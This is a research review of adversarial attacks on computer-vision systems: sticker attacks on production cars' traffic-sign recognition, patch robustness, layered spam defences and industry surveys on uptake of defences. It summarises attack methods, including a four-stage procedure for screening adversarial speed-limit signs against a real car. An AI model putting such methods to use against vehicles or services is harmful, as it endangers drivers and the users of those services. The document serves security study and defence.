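The main evidence comes from traffic sign recognition, a feature that uses a camera behind the windscreen to read road signs and show them to the driver. Researchers had published many physical attacks on it but tested almost all of them on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three of the attacks on production cars.

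The researchers borrowed or rented four vehicle models from 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they name five candidates (a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't say which four they used. They had five functions to attack, since Car 1 recognizes only stop signs, Car 2 recognizes stop signs and speed limit signs, and Cars 3 and 4 recognize only speed limit signs.

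All three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, were hiding attacks, in which printed stickers on a real sign make the detector miss it. Each had already transferred between models in the physical world. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. In the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP2, SIB and FTE succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

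The cars' software is closed, so the researchers had to use transfer attacks, computing the sticker patterns on two public object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Five functions, three attacks and the two detectors gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

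| Attack | Surrogate model | Transfer success in the original paper | Car 2, stop sign | The other four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 12 runs |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | YOLO v5 | 46.1% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |

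The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the best published transfer rate, and its paper reported fooling an unnamed commercial vehicle, but the attack failed on all four cars.

The two successful combinations both targeted Car 2's stop-sign function and worked on every run. RP2 had transferred between academic models less than a fifth of the time, so this car was easier to fool than those models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms or may be using an older model design, but they couldn't inspect the software to check. They reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

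The 6.67% average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any one car. An attacker who wanted Car 2 to miss a stop sign could rent a car of the same model, try six patterns and find two that work reliably.

Each combination also had only three runs. An attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. The 72 straight failures on the other four functions are much stronger evidence, even though many of those runs shared the same car and pattern.

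The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every vehicle sold by all five candidate brands, including a brand they didn't test and many models they never drove.

### How a car stores a sign

Wang and colleagues noticed that Cars 2, 3 and 4 show a new speed limit only when they are halfway past the sign. By then the sign has left the camera's view, so the software must have stored it earlier.

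To find out how long the cars store a sign, the researchers parked each one, held up a sign at the roadside for one to three seconds, and took it away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the empty spot. In every trial, Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there and cleared it only after passing its position. Car 1 never behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking typically carries a detection forward for at most three seconds when the detector misses a few frames.

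Wang and colleagues use the term spatial memorization for a design in which the car stores a detected sign's type and location until it has passed the sign. One detection on the approach is enough to defeat an attack that tries to hide the sign, because later misses don't erase the stored sign. The same design also helps attacks that use a fake sign, since the car stores a single false detection in the same way.

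Memorization can't explain all of the results, because Car 1 resisted every attack without it, and Car 2, the only car the attacks fooled, has it. The researchers call it "one potential major factor" and leave open what else contributed. Map data is an unlikely explanation, because no map would include temporary signs on a car-park roof.

### The arithmetic of hiding and faking

Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time must work on all 20, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A fake sign that the detector accepts 10% of the time needs to be accepted only once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

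| Independent detection moments | Hiding attack, 90% at each moment | Fake sign, 10% at each moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

For an even chance of success over 20 moments, the hiding attack would need a 96.6% chance of working at each moment because it must work at all of them, while the fake sign would need only a 3.4% chance because it has to work just once.

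Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a measure that other researchers can calculate without a car. Let d be the distance over which the car can see the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to detect and store a sign. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) detection moments. The experimenter divides the distance into n ranges and measures the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in each range, fᵢ. The chances of system-level success are

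hiding: f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

faking: 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n).

If hiding an object and faking one have the same success rate on each frame, faking is never harder overall, because it has to succeed on only one frame, while hiding has to succeed on all of them. With five independent frames and a 50% success rate on each, hiding works 3.1% of the time and faking works 96.9% of the time.

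Earlier papers usually measured an attack's average success over all frames, which can hide a weakness that makes the attack fail against the whole system. In an outdoor white-box test, RP2 had an average success rate of 56.8%. It hid a stop sign in at least 99.9% of frames beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. At 30 mph over 30 metres, the formula gives a system-level success rate of about 15% if the car needs one second to store a sign, and about 2% if it needs half a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and storage times up to one second.

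| Hiding attack | White-box: frames | White-box: system | Transfer: frames | Transfer: system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The transfer figures are averages over six academic models. For RP2 and FTE, the system-level estimate is higher for the transfer attack than for the white-box attack, although the white-box attack fooled more frames. The estimate multiplies success rates across distance ranges, and each white-box attack nearly always failed in at least one range, which brought its estimate close to zero.

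Ranking attacks by estimated system-level success reverses some frame-level comparisons. In the white-box test, SIB's hiding version fooled about three times as many frames as its fake-sign version, but the fake-sign version had higher estimated system-level success, 87.6% against 45.1%. Under transfer, the estimates were 64.2% for the fake-sign version and 12.4% for the hiding version. A pattern that nests one fake sign inside another raised average frame-level success by 22% over a simpler pattern, but raised estimated system-level success only from 98.2% to 100%.

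All these fake-sign figures are calculations from academic models. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so they didn't show that a fake sign would fool one. If the calculations hold, memorization makes cars more vulnerable to fake signs than the older measure suggested, because a defence would have to stop a fake sign at every moment but would need to reveal a real sign that an attack is hiding only once.

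### Correlated moments and late detections

Detection moments are correlated in practice, because successive frames show the same stickers to the same model in nearly the same light and from nearly the same angle. An attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. This makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed and fake signs less likely to. If all 20 moments always had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the fake sign 10%. If they behaved like four independent groups, the figures would be 66% and 34%.

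The results on Car 2 suggest strong correlation or a very effective attack. If each run had only a 12% chance of success, all three runs would succeed in about one of every 550 sets of three, but this happened in two of the 30 combinations.

The slow test speed also made it harder for the attacks to succeed. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, roughly the distance at which the runs began. At 30 mph it takes less than four. If a car needs one second to store a sign and each second is independent, an attack that hides the sign with 90% success in each second would succeed on about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues chose 5 mph because it was the parking structure's speed limit. Nobody knows whether more of their attacks would have worked at road speeds.

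The definition of success also ignores timing. If a stop sign appears on the display just before the car reaches it, the attack counts as a failure. But a car travelling at 30 mph that first detects the sign from 30 metres can stop with a steady deceleration of about 3 m/s². From 15 metres it must brake hard, at about 6 m/s², even if it starts braking immediately. An attack like the white-box version of RP2, which works at long range and fails close up, would score badly on this measure but could still make an automated car overrun the line.

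### The production car of 2019

An earlier test gave attackers a much better result. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, worked in the automotive security unit of Harman, which supplies electronics to carmakers. They wanted a production car to read the wrong speed limit, and had no access to its software beyond the final reading. Their method had four stages:

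1. They trained their own classifiers on German speed-limit signs and computed perturbations against them. They allowed only shades of grey, so that the changes would look like wear or sun damage.
2. They showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television screen, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran the photographs through a different classifier.
3. They kept about 100 candidates that fooled this second classifier from more than 90% of the usable positions, and selected the final signs by hand.
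4. They printed those signs at full size, set them up around a test track in the Negev desert and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h over several hours.

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. The researchers had expected fewer than 5% of their attacks to transfer.

The 40% was measured after heavy screening and on one unnamed car, so it doesn't show how often an unscreened sign would work. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as a success if it froze the recognition system for about a minute, as some did, and as a failure if the car didn't react. In a hiding attack, the attacker wants no reaction, so the 40% and the later 6.67% measure different things.

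The screening probably explains part of the difference too. Wang and colleagues printed only twelve attack patterns, one for each combination of sign, attack and surrogate model. Morgulis and colleagues started with more than a hundred times as many and discarded the weak ones before printing any. A patient attacker with a television and a classifier could screen patterns the same way, so 6.67% is better read as the success rate of published attacks used unmodified than as a limit on what attackers can achieve.

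Memorization would affect wrong-number attacks differently in different cars. If the software keeps its first reading, the attack has to work when the sign is farthest away, but if a later reading replaces the first, the attack has to work close up. Wang and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### Camera angles and compression

To matter in practice, a perturbation has to still work after being photographed. Researchers often test this by pasting a patch into an image and rotating or shrinking it digitally. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared this digital test with real photographs. Yuan and Zhang computed a patch for each of seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book. They then printed the patches, attached them to the objects and took about 305 pictures of each object from different positions. The patches were white-box attacks on the same classifier that classified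 the pictures.

Overall, the printed patches succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs, close to the 51.72% predicted by the digital test. But the digital test was badly wrong for particular views. For photographs taken from less than a metre away and at an angle of more than 45 degrees, it predicted 59.85% success, but the actual rate was 0.19%. A real patch seen from the side is foreshortened and partly out of sight, whereas the digital version always appeared to face the camera.

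Digital tests don't always exaggerate how well an attack works. Beyond three metres, the real patches succeeded in 20% to 25% of photographs, while the digital test predicted only 8% to 14%. Physical attacks don't always fail at steep angles either. Between one and three metres, views from beyond 45 degrees had a success rate of 66.89%, the highest of any group.

Yuan and Zhang then built three-dimensional reconstructions of 28 road scenes from recordings by the driverless-car company Waymo, and added patches meant to make a detector miss a traffic sign. The patches worked from favourable positions, but their effect fell off faster with angle and distance than it had around everyday objects. The effect also depended on direction, because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. These results come from rendered images, and the renderings had overstated real success beyond three metres,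 so the true effect at road distances may be weaker.

Attackers can prepare for changes of view by optimising a patch over many simulated angles, sizes and positions. In a separate set of scenes, patches made without these simulated views had almost no effect away from the original viewpoint. Simulating only blur and noise helped very little. Morgulis and colleagues had also optimised over simulated views in 2019, using a new batch of random transformations at each optimisation step.

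Websites usually compress uploaded pictures, which can weaken an attack. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) altered photographs of cats until a classifier labelled them as dogs, then saved them as JPEG files. They counted an image as surviving if it lost less than 0.05 of the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. The survival rate was 1.33% to 2% for two versions of SimBA, an attack that makes many small separate changes, and 15.33% for the Square Attack, which overlays larger blocks. It was 18.67% for an attack that the researchers designed with compression in mind.

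That criterion is strict. Under a looser one, which let an image lose up to 0.3 of the confidence, 89.33% of the new attack's images passed, compared with 26.67% for the Square Attack and less than 5% for either version of SimBA. Compression removes fine detail, so it mainly stops attacks that don't account for it. The experiment covered only one target model and one pair of labels.

### From detection to driving

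*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes self-driving cars in which perception identifies and tracks objects, planning chooses a path, and control turns that path into steering and braking. Each stage relies on the one before, so a false detection can affect how the car brakes. But a brief error may have no such effect. A tracker can keep following an object that the detector misses for a few frames, and a missed sign does not change the car's motion if the detector finds it before the car needs to brake.

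*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites a study by Wang and others in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still fail once the test included tracking, planning and control. In another study it cites, by Sato and others, patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. Lane-centring may be an easier target because the system steers continuously and does not need to recognise a particular object.

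Nguyen and colleagues ran attacks on small research cars moving at one to two metres per second. In each 13-second run, a neural network used images of the road to predict a point to steer towards. They assumed an attacker who had already broken into the car's software and knew the model completely. PGD, the multi-step attack, made the car deviate from its normal steering. But its gradient calculations had to run inside the control loop, so the car processed fewer frames per second, which a defender could notice.

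Simpler methods left less of a trace. Changing the steering command after the network had produced it caused large deviations with almost no extra computation, as did projecting false lane lines onto the road. An attacker who could change the steering command would have little reason to perturb pixels. The cars were also easy to attack because they had one camera, no defences and a simple controller that turned the network's output directly into steering. The results show that perception errors can change a vehicle's path, but they are limited evidence of what would happen in a commercial car with several sensors.

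Many driverless cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. An image that fools the camera won't necessarily fool the other sensors. Khan and colleagues argue that combining sensors also lets attackers target the rules that reconcile conflicting readings. They describe objects designed to mislead camera, radar and lidar together, and false lidar signals placed to match the camera image. They also simulated an attack that combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals. Few of the 48 studies in their review examined combined sensors, and the review lists limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps, so it's unclear how much protection the extra sensors provide.

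Other added components can also create openings for attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack by Xiao and others on the step that shrinks an image before it reaches the model. The shrunken image shows something different from the original. The product gives the wrong answer even though the model labels the shrunken image correctly, so making the model more robust wouldn't help.

### What it costs to keep trying

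Laboratory tests of trial-and-error attacks usually let the attacker query the model for free and without limit. Panebianco and colleagues allowed SimBA up to 100,000 rounds and the Square Attack up to 10,000. They note that a real service may flag a sudden burst of queries, and that frequent queries cost money.

Replacing blocked accounts can cost an attacker far more than the queries. Suppose an attack needs N queries at a price of c each, every query has a probability q of getting the account blocked, and a replacement account costs A. The expected cost is N × (c + qA). With invented prices, 1,000 queries at a tenth of a cent each cost $1. If 1% of queries lead to a block and a new account costs $5, the attacker can expect to spend another $50 on about ten accounts. An attacker with only one account has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing all 1,000 queries.

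A physical system is slow to query even when no software limits the number of queries. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to drive past 14 signs three times each, or about three minutes per run. At that pace, 1,000 queries would take roughly 48 hours of driving, and an attacker would also have to print and mount each new pattern. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied was also slow to query, because a phisher would have to subscribe to the security product, visit their own page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist to learn the detector's verdict.

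Query limits don't stop transfer attacks, which need no queries until the final attempt, and they do little against someone who can buy the product and test it privately. Panebianco and colleagues also cite published methods for evading defences that look for suspicious sequences of queries.

### Facebook's four layers

A large online service can combine several of these obstacles. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describe how Facebook fights spam. In their example, a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with a link. Research papers usually model this as a contest with one classifier that looks at the picture and immediately answers yes or no. Facebook has four layers:

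1. *Automation* looks for scripts and bots. It blocks attackers who query the system repeatedly over a short time.
2. *Access* checks whether the account is fake or stolen, since posting requires one.
3. *Activity* looks for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users, such as how fast an account acts and whom it contacts.
4. *Application* examines the content itself. Deep-learning classifiers for nudity or hate speech do most of their work here, and according to the slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, few events get this far.

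The layers share information. If an account looks suspicious at the access layer but the evidence is inconclusive, the activity layer can lower the limit on how often the account may act. A separate step then determines the response, which might be a ban, a test to check that the user is human, or waiting. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time. The spammer therefore gets very little of the clear feedback that trial and error depends on.

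Layers reduce the value of a perturbation. If each of the four layers independently lets half of all spam through, one post in sixteen, or 6.25%, gets past all four. A perfect adversarial example would always get past the content classifier, but this would only double the total to 12.5%, because the other three layers don't use the pixels. The spammer might gain as much from a more convincing account.

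Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for what each layer stops, so outsiders can't check how well the arrangement works. The protection is also uneven. The first three layers check for bots, bad accounts and unusual behaviour, but a real person who posts one forbidden picture from a long-standing account may trigger none of them, leaving only the content classifier to stop the picture. Such users can't easily send thousands of test images, but they can still crop the picture, draw over it or try a pattern that someone else has computed.

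## What practitioners know, do and decline to do

People inside Facebook have described its layers in print, which is unusual. For most other organisations, outsiders have to rely on what staff tell researchers in interviews and questionnaires. These answers are a fair guide to how many practitioners have heard of adversarial examples, but a much poorer guide to how many have done anything about them.

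### Five levels of uptake

A firm can take up this research in at least five ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| Level | What counts | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Staff know that people can design inputs to fool the model | Answers to open questions that don't mention such attacks first |
| Testing | Someone attacks the firm's own model before release | Test reports, staff time, attack tools in the release process |
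| Deployed defence | The running product contains a defence | Training code, or an outside test in which attacks fail more often than on a similar undefended model |
| Requirement | A law, standard or contract demands testing or protection | The text, and records of someone checking compliance |
| Indirect use | The firm uses a method from the field for another purpose, such as better accuracy | Technical documentation that names the method |

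A firm can reach one level without reaching those above it in the table. The supplier of a vision model may have built in a defence that the buyer's engineers know nothing about. A developer may use adversarial training only because it helps with ordinary images. A legal requirement may exist long before anyone acts on it. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, for example, names both evasion (attacks with adversarial examples) and poisoned training data, but *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* stresses that the act calls for measures only "where appropriate".

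Surveys are best at measuring awareness. They can detect a deployed defence only if the respondent knows about it and is willing to disclose it.

### Interviews and surveys since 2020

Siva Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). They spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organisation, sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government.

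All 28 organizations interviewed by Siva Kumar and colleagues said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only five said they had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, which covers poisoned data and stolen models as well as adversarial examples. Six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Three said they currently secured their machine-learning systems, and 22 said they did not. One security analyst said that phishing and malware were the main threats and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

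The interviewers also asked each organisation to pick, from a list of eleven attacks, the one that would hurt it most. Ten picked poisoning, six model theft and two adversarial examples, while none picked physical adversarial examples.

In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues published a study whose title quotes a practitioner who "never thought about securing" their machine-learning systems. According to *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, they found that security awareness was low overall, but somewhat higher among people who develop models than among those who only apply them. Later papers give the sample size as either 83 or 72.

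Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and found evidence of rudimentary attacks on AI systems. Summarising these interviews in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) report that some participants thought adversarial machine learning was important, while others were unaware of it or unconcerned. Many did not clearly separate it from ordinary computer security. Kakkad and colleagues also describe 21 interviews by Mink and colleagues, who identified lack of exposure to the subject and its tools as a main obstacle to awareness.

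*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger survey, with 139 respondents. The researchers asked an open question about the most pressing security challenges before naming any attack. Three respondents mentioned evasion and seven mentioned poisoning. The researchers classed 35 concerns as ordinary security problems, such as access control, and 52 as problems with data.

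Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Most of their descriptions were vague or concerned something else, such as botnets or hijacked computing resources. Three respondents described evasion. One reported job applicants gaming a recruitment system, and two reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, though both doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

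The survey also described evasion to respondents in two sentences, without naming it, and asked why it was or wasn't relevant to them. These were the most common reasons.

| Why evasion is relevant | Replies | Why evasion is irrelevant | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would make the model perform worse | 11 | Attackers can't reach the input data | 11 |
| It matters, but as a malfunction and not an attack | 6 | It doesn't apply to this use | 10 |
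| It would lead to wrong decisions | 4 | Nobody would have a motive | 7 |
| It is easy to do | 4 | Some defence is already in place | 4 |
| It is hard to defend against | 4 | It is hard to do | 3 |

Most people who dismissed evasion gave a reason specific to their own system. But some had misunderstood the question. Five of their replies were about training data, which evasion doesn't alter.

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They asked mainly who could access the respondents' models and data, so real systems can be compared with the assumptions in research papers.

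In the newest and smallest of these studies, Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals in security and machine learning. They recruited some through posters at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be considerably older than the paper. Five participants said they had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Of the eight with experience of neural networks, five thought the most likely attack on such networks was poisoning, and two thought it was altered inputs. One participant kept up with the subject by reading papers from SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Others relied on blogs, news sites and social media.

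Kakkad and colleagues ran six tests on 12 people and report that those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, with p-values of 0.017 for education and 0.035 for work experience. A background in machine learning made no significant difference. A standard correction for running six tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and neither security result meets it.

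### Who answered, and who worked on vision

These studies offer little evidence on vision systems in particular. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical adversarial examples ranked low because none of the organisations they studied had a physical component like a car or drone. In the 2022 survey, eight respondents (5.7%) gave computer vision as their organisation's area, too few to analyse separately. Others may have used image models in healthcare or another field. Seven of the 12 professionals in the 2026 study had used convolutional networks, the usual design for images, but they may not have run a vision product.

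The size of the inputs gives a rough limit on how many of the 2023 respondents worked with images. About 27% worked with inputs of 10 to 100 features and 26% with 100 to 1,000. A CIFAR-10 picture, tiny by commercial standards, has 3,072 colour values. If respondents counted each colour value as a feature, more than half described a project whose inputs were too small for even a CIFAR-10 picture. About 9% worked for carmakers or their suppliers, the group most likely to face the traffic-sign attacks described earlier.

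The samples are also small or self-selected. Five of the 28 organisations had working knowledge, which in a random sample would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 6% to 37%. The sample wasn't random, and Siva Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it had no start-ups and too many security-sensitive organisations. For the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through an online community for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. Nine people they approached declined because they felt they didn't know enough or the topic wasn't relevant to them. Both the recruitment method and these refusals suggest that the survey overstates awareness.

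Secrecy could bias the results the other way. Firms have a reason to hide which defences they use, because disclosure would help attackers. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) cites a suggestion that industry may already have useful defences against model extraction (copying a model by querying it) that never appeared in academic papers. The same could be true of adversarial examples. An anonymous questionnaire only partly solves the problem, and one person refused to take part in the 2022 survey over confidentiality.

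The results may also be out of date, because the main answers are from 2020 to 2023. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, because they wanted respondents who handled models or data directly. A firm that now sends its images to a general-purpose model run by another company would therefore fall outside the sample.

### The access attackers need and the access they get

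Grosse and colleagues examined how often the assumptions in research papers hold in practice. They used the literature to work out what each of the six most studied attacks on AI systems requires. The attacker might need to alter the training data, know the model's weights, submit inputs or see the outputs. They then asked practitioners which of these a third party, meaning anyone outside the company and its clients, could do with their system. They counted an attack as possible on a system if the respondent's answers met all of the attack's requirements.

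| Attack | What the attacker needs | Respondents whose systems allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning (making the model worse through its training data) | To alter training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor (training the model to react to a secret trigger) | To alter training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | To know the weights and submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | To submit inputs, without knowing the weights | 34.6% |
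| Model stealing | To submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | To submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference (learning general properties of the training data) | To know the weights | 4.8% |

Papers on defences usually assume a white-box attacker, who could get the necessary access to about one system in 25. A black-box attacker could get it to about one in three. These shares treat a system as closed if the respondent skipped any of the four access questions, as a quarter did. Excluding those respondents would raise the figures to 5.5% for white-box evasion and 46% for black-box evasion.

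Grosse and colleagues describe the 4.1% as the share of models vulnerable to white-box evasion, which overstates their result because they measured access and did not attack any of the systems. The figure may also understate what attackers can find out. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a third-party model on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and use it to compute a transfer attack. Poisoning can also be indirect, because some firms that kept their training data closed had collected most of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it beforehand.

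The researchers also compared the number of queries a system allows with the number that black-box evasion methods need, based on an earlier review of eleven methods.

| Queries a third party may make | Respondents | Black-box methods that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
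| Unlimited | 15.6% | 0 |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on a range that is rare in practice, since most methods need 100 to 1,000 queries and fewer than 5% of respondents set their limit there. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000 or has no limit. About 24% of respondents, more than half of those who allowed any queries, allowed more than 1,000, which is enough for ten of the eleven methods. The mismatch therefore mainly concerns the 15.5% whose systems accept fewer than 100, where only two of the methods would work. Grosse and colleagues do point out that firms can easily add a limit, so a security assessment shouldn't depend on the current setting.

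Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs. An attacker can't use trial and error against these systems and would have to rely on transfer. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on this case, including attacks by people who know neither the model nor its training data.

These questions suit online services better than cameras. A respondent who runs a face-recognition camera or plate reader could truthfully answer that no outsider can query the model, even though anyone who walks or drives past submits an input.

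### Why firms hold back

Practitioners' own answers most directly support lack of knowledge as the explanation for thin uptake. Only 28.7% of respondents to the 2022 survey said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and 17.3% said they knew about adversarial machine learning, machine learning and security. Those who knew about attacks rated them as more relevant and had taken more protective measures. Grosse and colleagues caution that the cause could run either way, since people who are already worried may choose to learn about the subject.

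But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because some well-informed people also hold back. Evtimov and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft Research, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and knew the research well. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they conclude that the attacks most often studied are not a significant concern for real deployments. The 2023 survey supports this too. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between knowledge of AI security and tighter access to models, data or outputs.

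A second possibility is that firms wait until they see an attack. In the 2022 survey, respondents who had experienced a circumvention, or who expected one, had more protective measures. Only 17.2% thought an attack on their AI systems within the next year was likely or very likely. However, the researchers could identify only five of the 24 reported circumventions as attacks on machine learning, and the measures included general ones such as documentation, plans for safe failure and incident response. The result shows that firms react to security trouble, but not that they would adopt adversarial training after encountering an adversarial example. Firms also can't react to such an attack if they don't recognise it.

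The drawbacks of defences probably matter more to firms that have got as far as considering one. About two-thirds of the professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues thought that security practices might reduce a model's accuracy. More than a third of the 2023 respondents needed results in real time, which makes it harder to use a method like randomized smoothing that classifies many copies of each image. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* describes a view opposed to its own, that defences go unused mainly because integrating them adds delay or expense, or requires changes to hardware and working practices, so publishing more of them wouldn't help much.

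Yet cost isn't among the five most common reasons for calling evasion irrelevant. Respondents mostly said that attackers couldn't reach the system or had no motive. Many firms may therefore have dismissed the threat before working out what a defence would cost.

Evtimov and colleagues give a further reason: real attackers aren't limited to tiny changes, so the available defences wouldn't stop the attacks they expect. In the systems they examined, weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. They also noticed that physical adversarial examples succeeded in some video frames and failed in others, and they suggest using that inconsistency as a warning sign. They inspected the systems directly, which gives stronger evidence than a questionnaire could, but they don't name the systems, and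 all the evidence comes from one company.

Sometimes nobody takes responsibility for the problem. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts expected libraries for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, to be secure against these attacks already. Ten of the 28 organisations bought machine learning as a service, and one interviewee expected the provider to supply "these robust algorithms and platforms". The provider may expect customers to judge the risks of their own use. Both sides can then know about an attack without either defending against it. The interviews don't show how often this happens, because they covered only the customers' side.

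Finally, other controls may be enough. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021), a conference talk, described lessons from a Microsoft team that attacked the company's own machine-learning systems to find weaknesses. One lesson was that access control and permissions were still the most important protection. Some respondents to the 2022 survey were not worried for the same reason, and one listed multifactor access, logging and encryption. A quarter of the 2023 respondents gave outsiders no access to training data, model, inputs or outputs.

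This explanation is good for a model that checks invoices inside a company, but weaker for many vision systems. A password protects the image file and the server, but it can't stop someone from holding a printed pattern in front of a camera or uploading a picture to a website that accepts them from the public.

The answers suggest that practitioners most often see no route or motive for an attack, and that many have never looked into it. Few of the participants run vision systems, so it is uncertain whether people who do would answer the same way.

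### The case for not building robust models

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that tackling robustness immediately would probably be counterproductive for most companies. They recommend making the model as accurate as possible and reducing the risk of attack in other ways.

Their argument rests on a calculation similar to the earlier break-even one. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that all mistakes are equally harmful, that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is equally accurate on attacked and ordinary inputs. The robust model then makes fewer errors only if A·p is greater than z. At 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, it must lose less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.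 These assumptions favor robust models, since even the best ones on the image benchmarks do far worse under attack.

Raff and colleagues then add the extra cost of building the robust model. If that model costs $50,000 more, is two points less accurate and 5% of its inputs are attacks, it makes 27,500 fewer errors per million inputs than the ordinary model. It would recover the extra cost over a million inputs if each error cost more than about $1.82. If only 2% of inputs are attacks, it makes more errors than the ordinary model, so it would not recover the extra cost however expensive each error was.

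They may overstate the extra computation needed for training. Citing Mądry and colleagues, they put it at 100 to over 1,000 times the usual amount, but those researchers' CIFAR-10 recipe takes only about eight times as much per training step. Larger datasets and longer training can raise the total.

For evasion, Raff and colleagues suggest several cheaper measures:

- The firm can make users register with a credit card or a cryptographic key before they get any predictions.
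- It can retrain the model regularly, for example every quarter, so that an attack prepared against the old version may stop working.
- It can add rules written by people that are hard to get round.
- It can have experts check a random sample of predictions.

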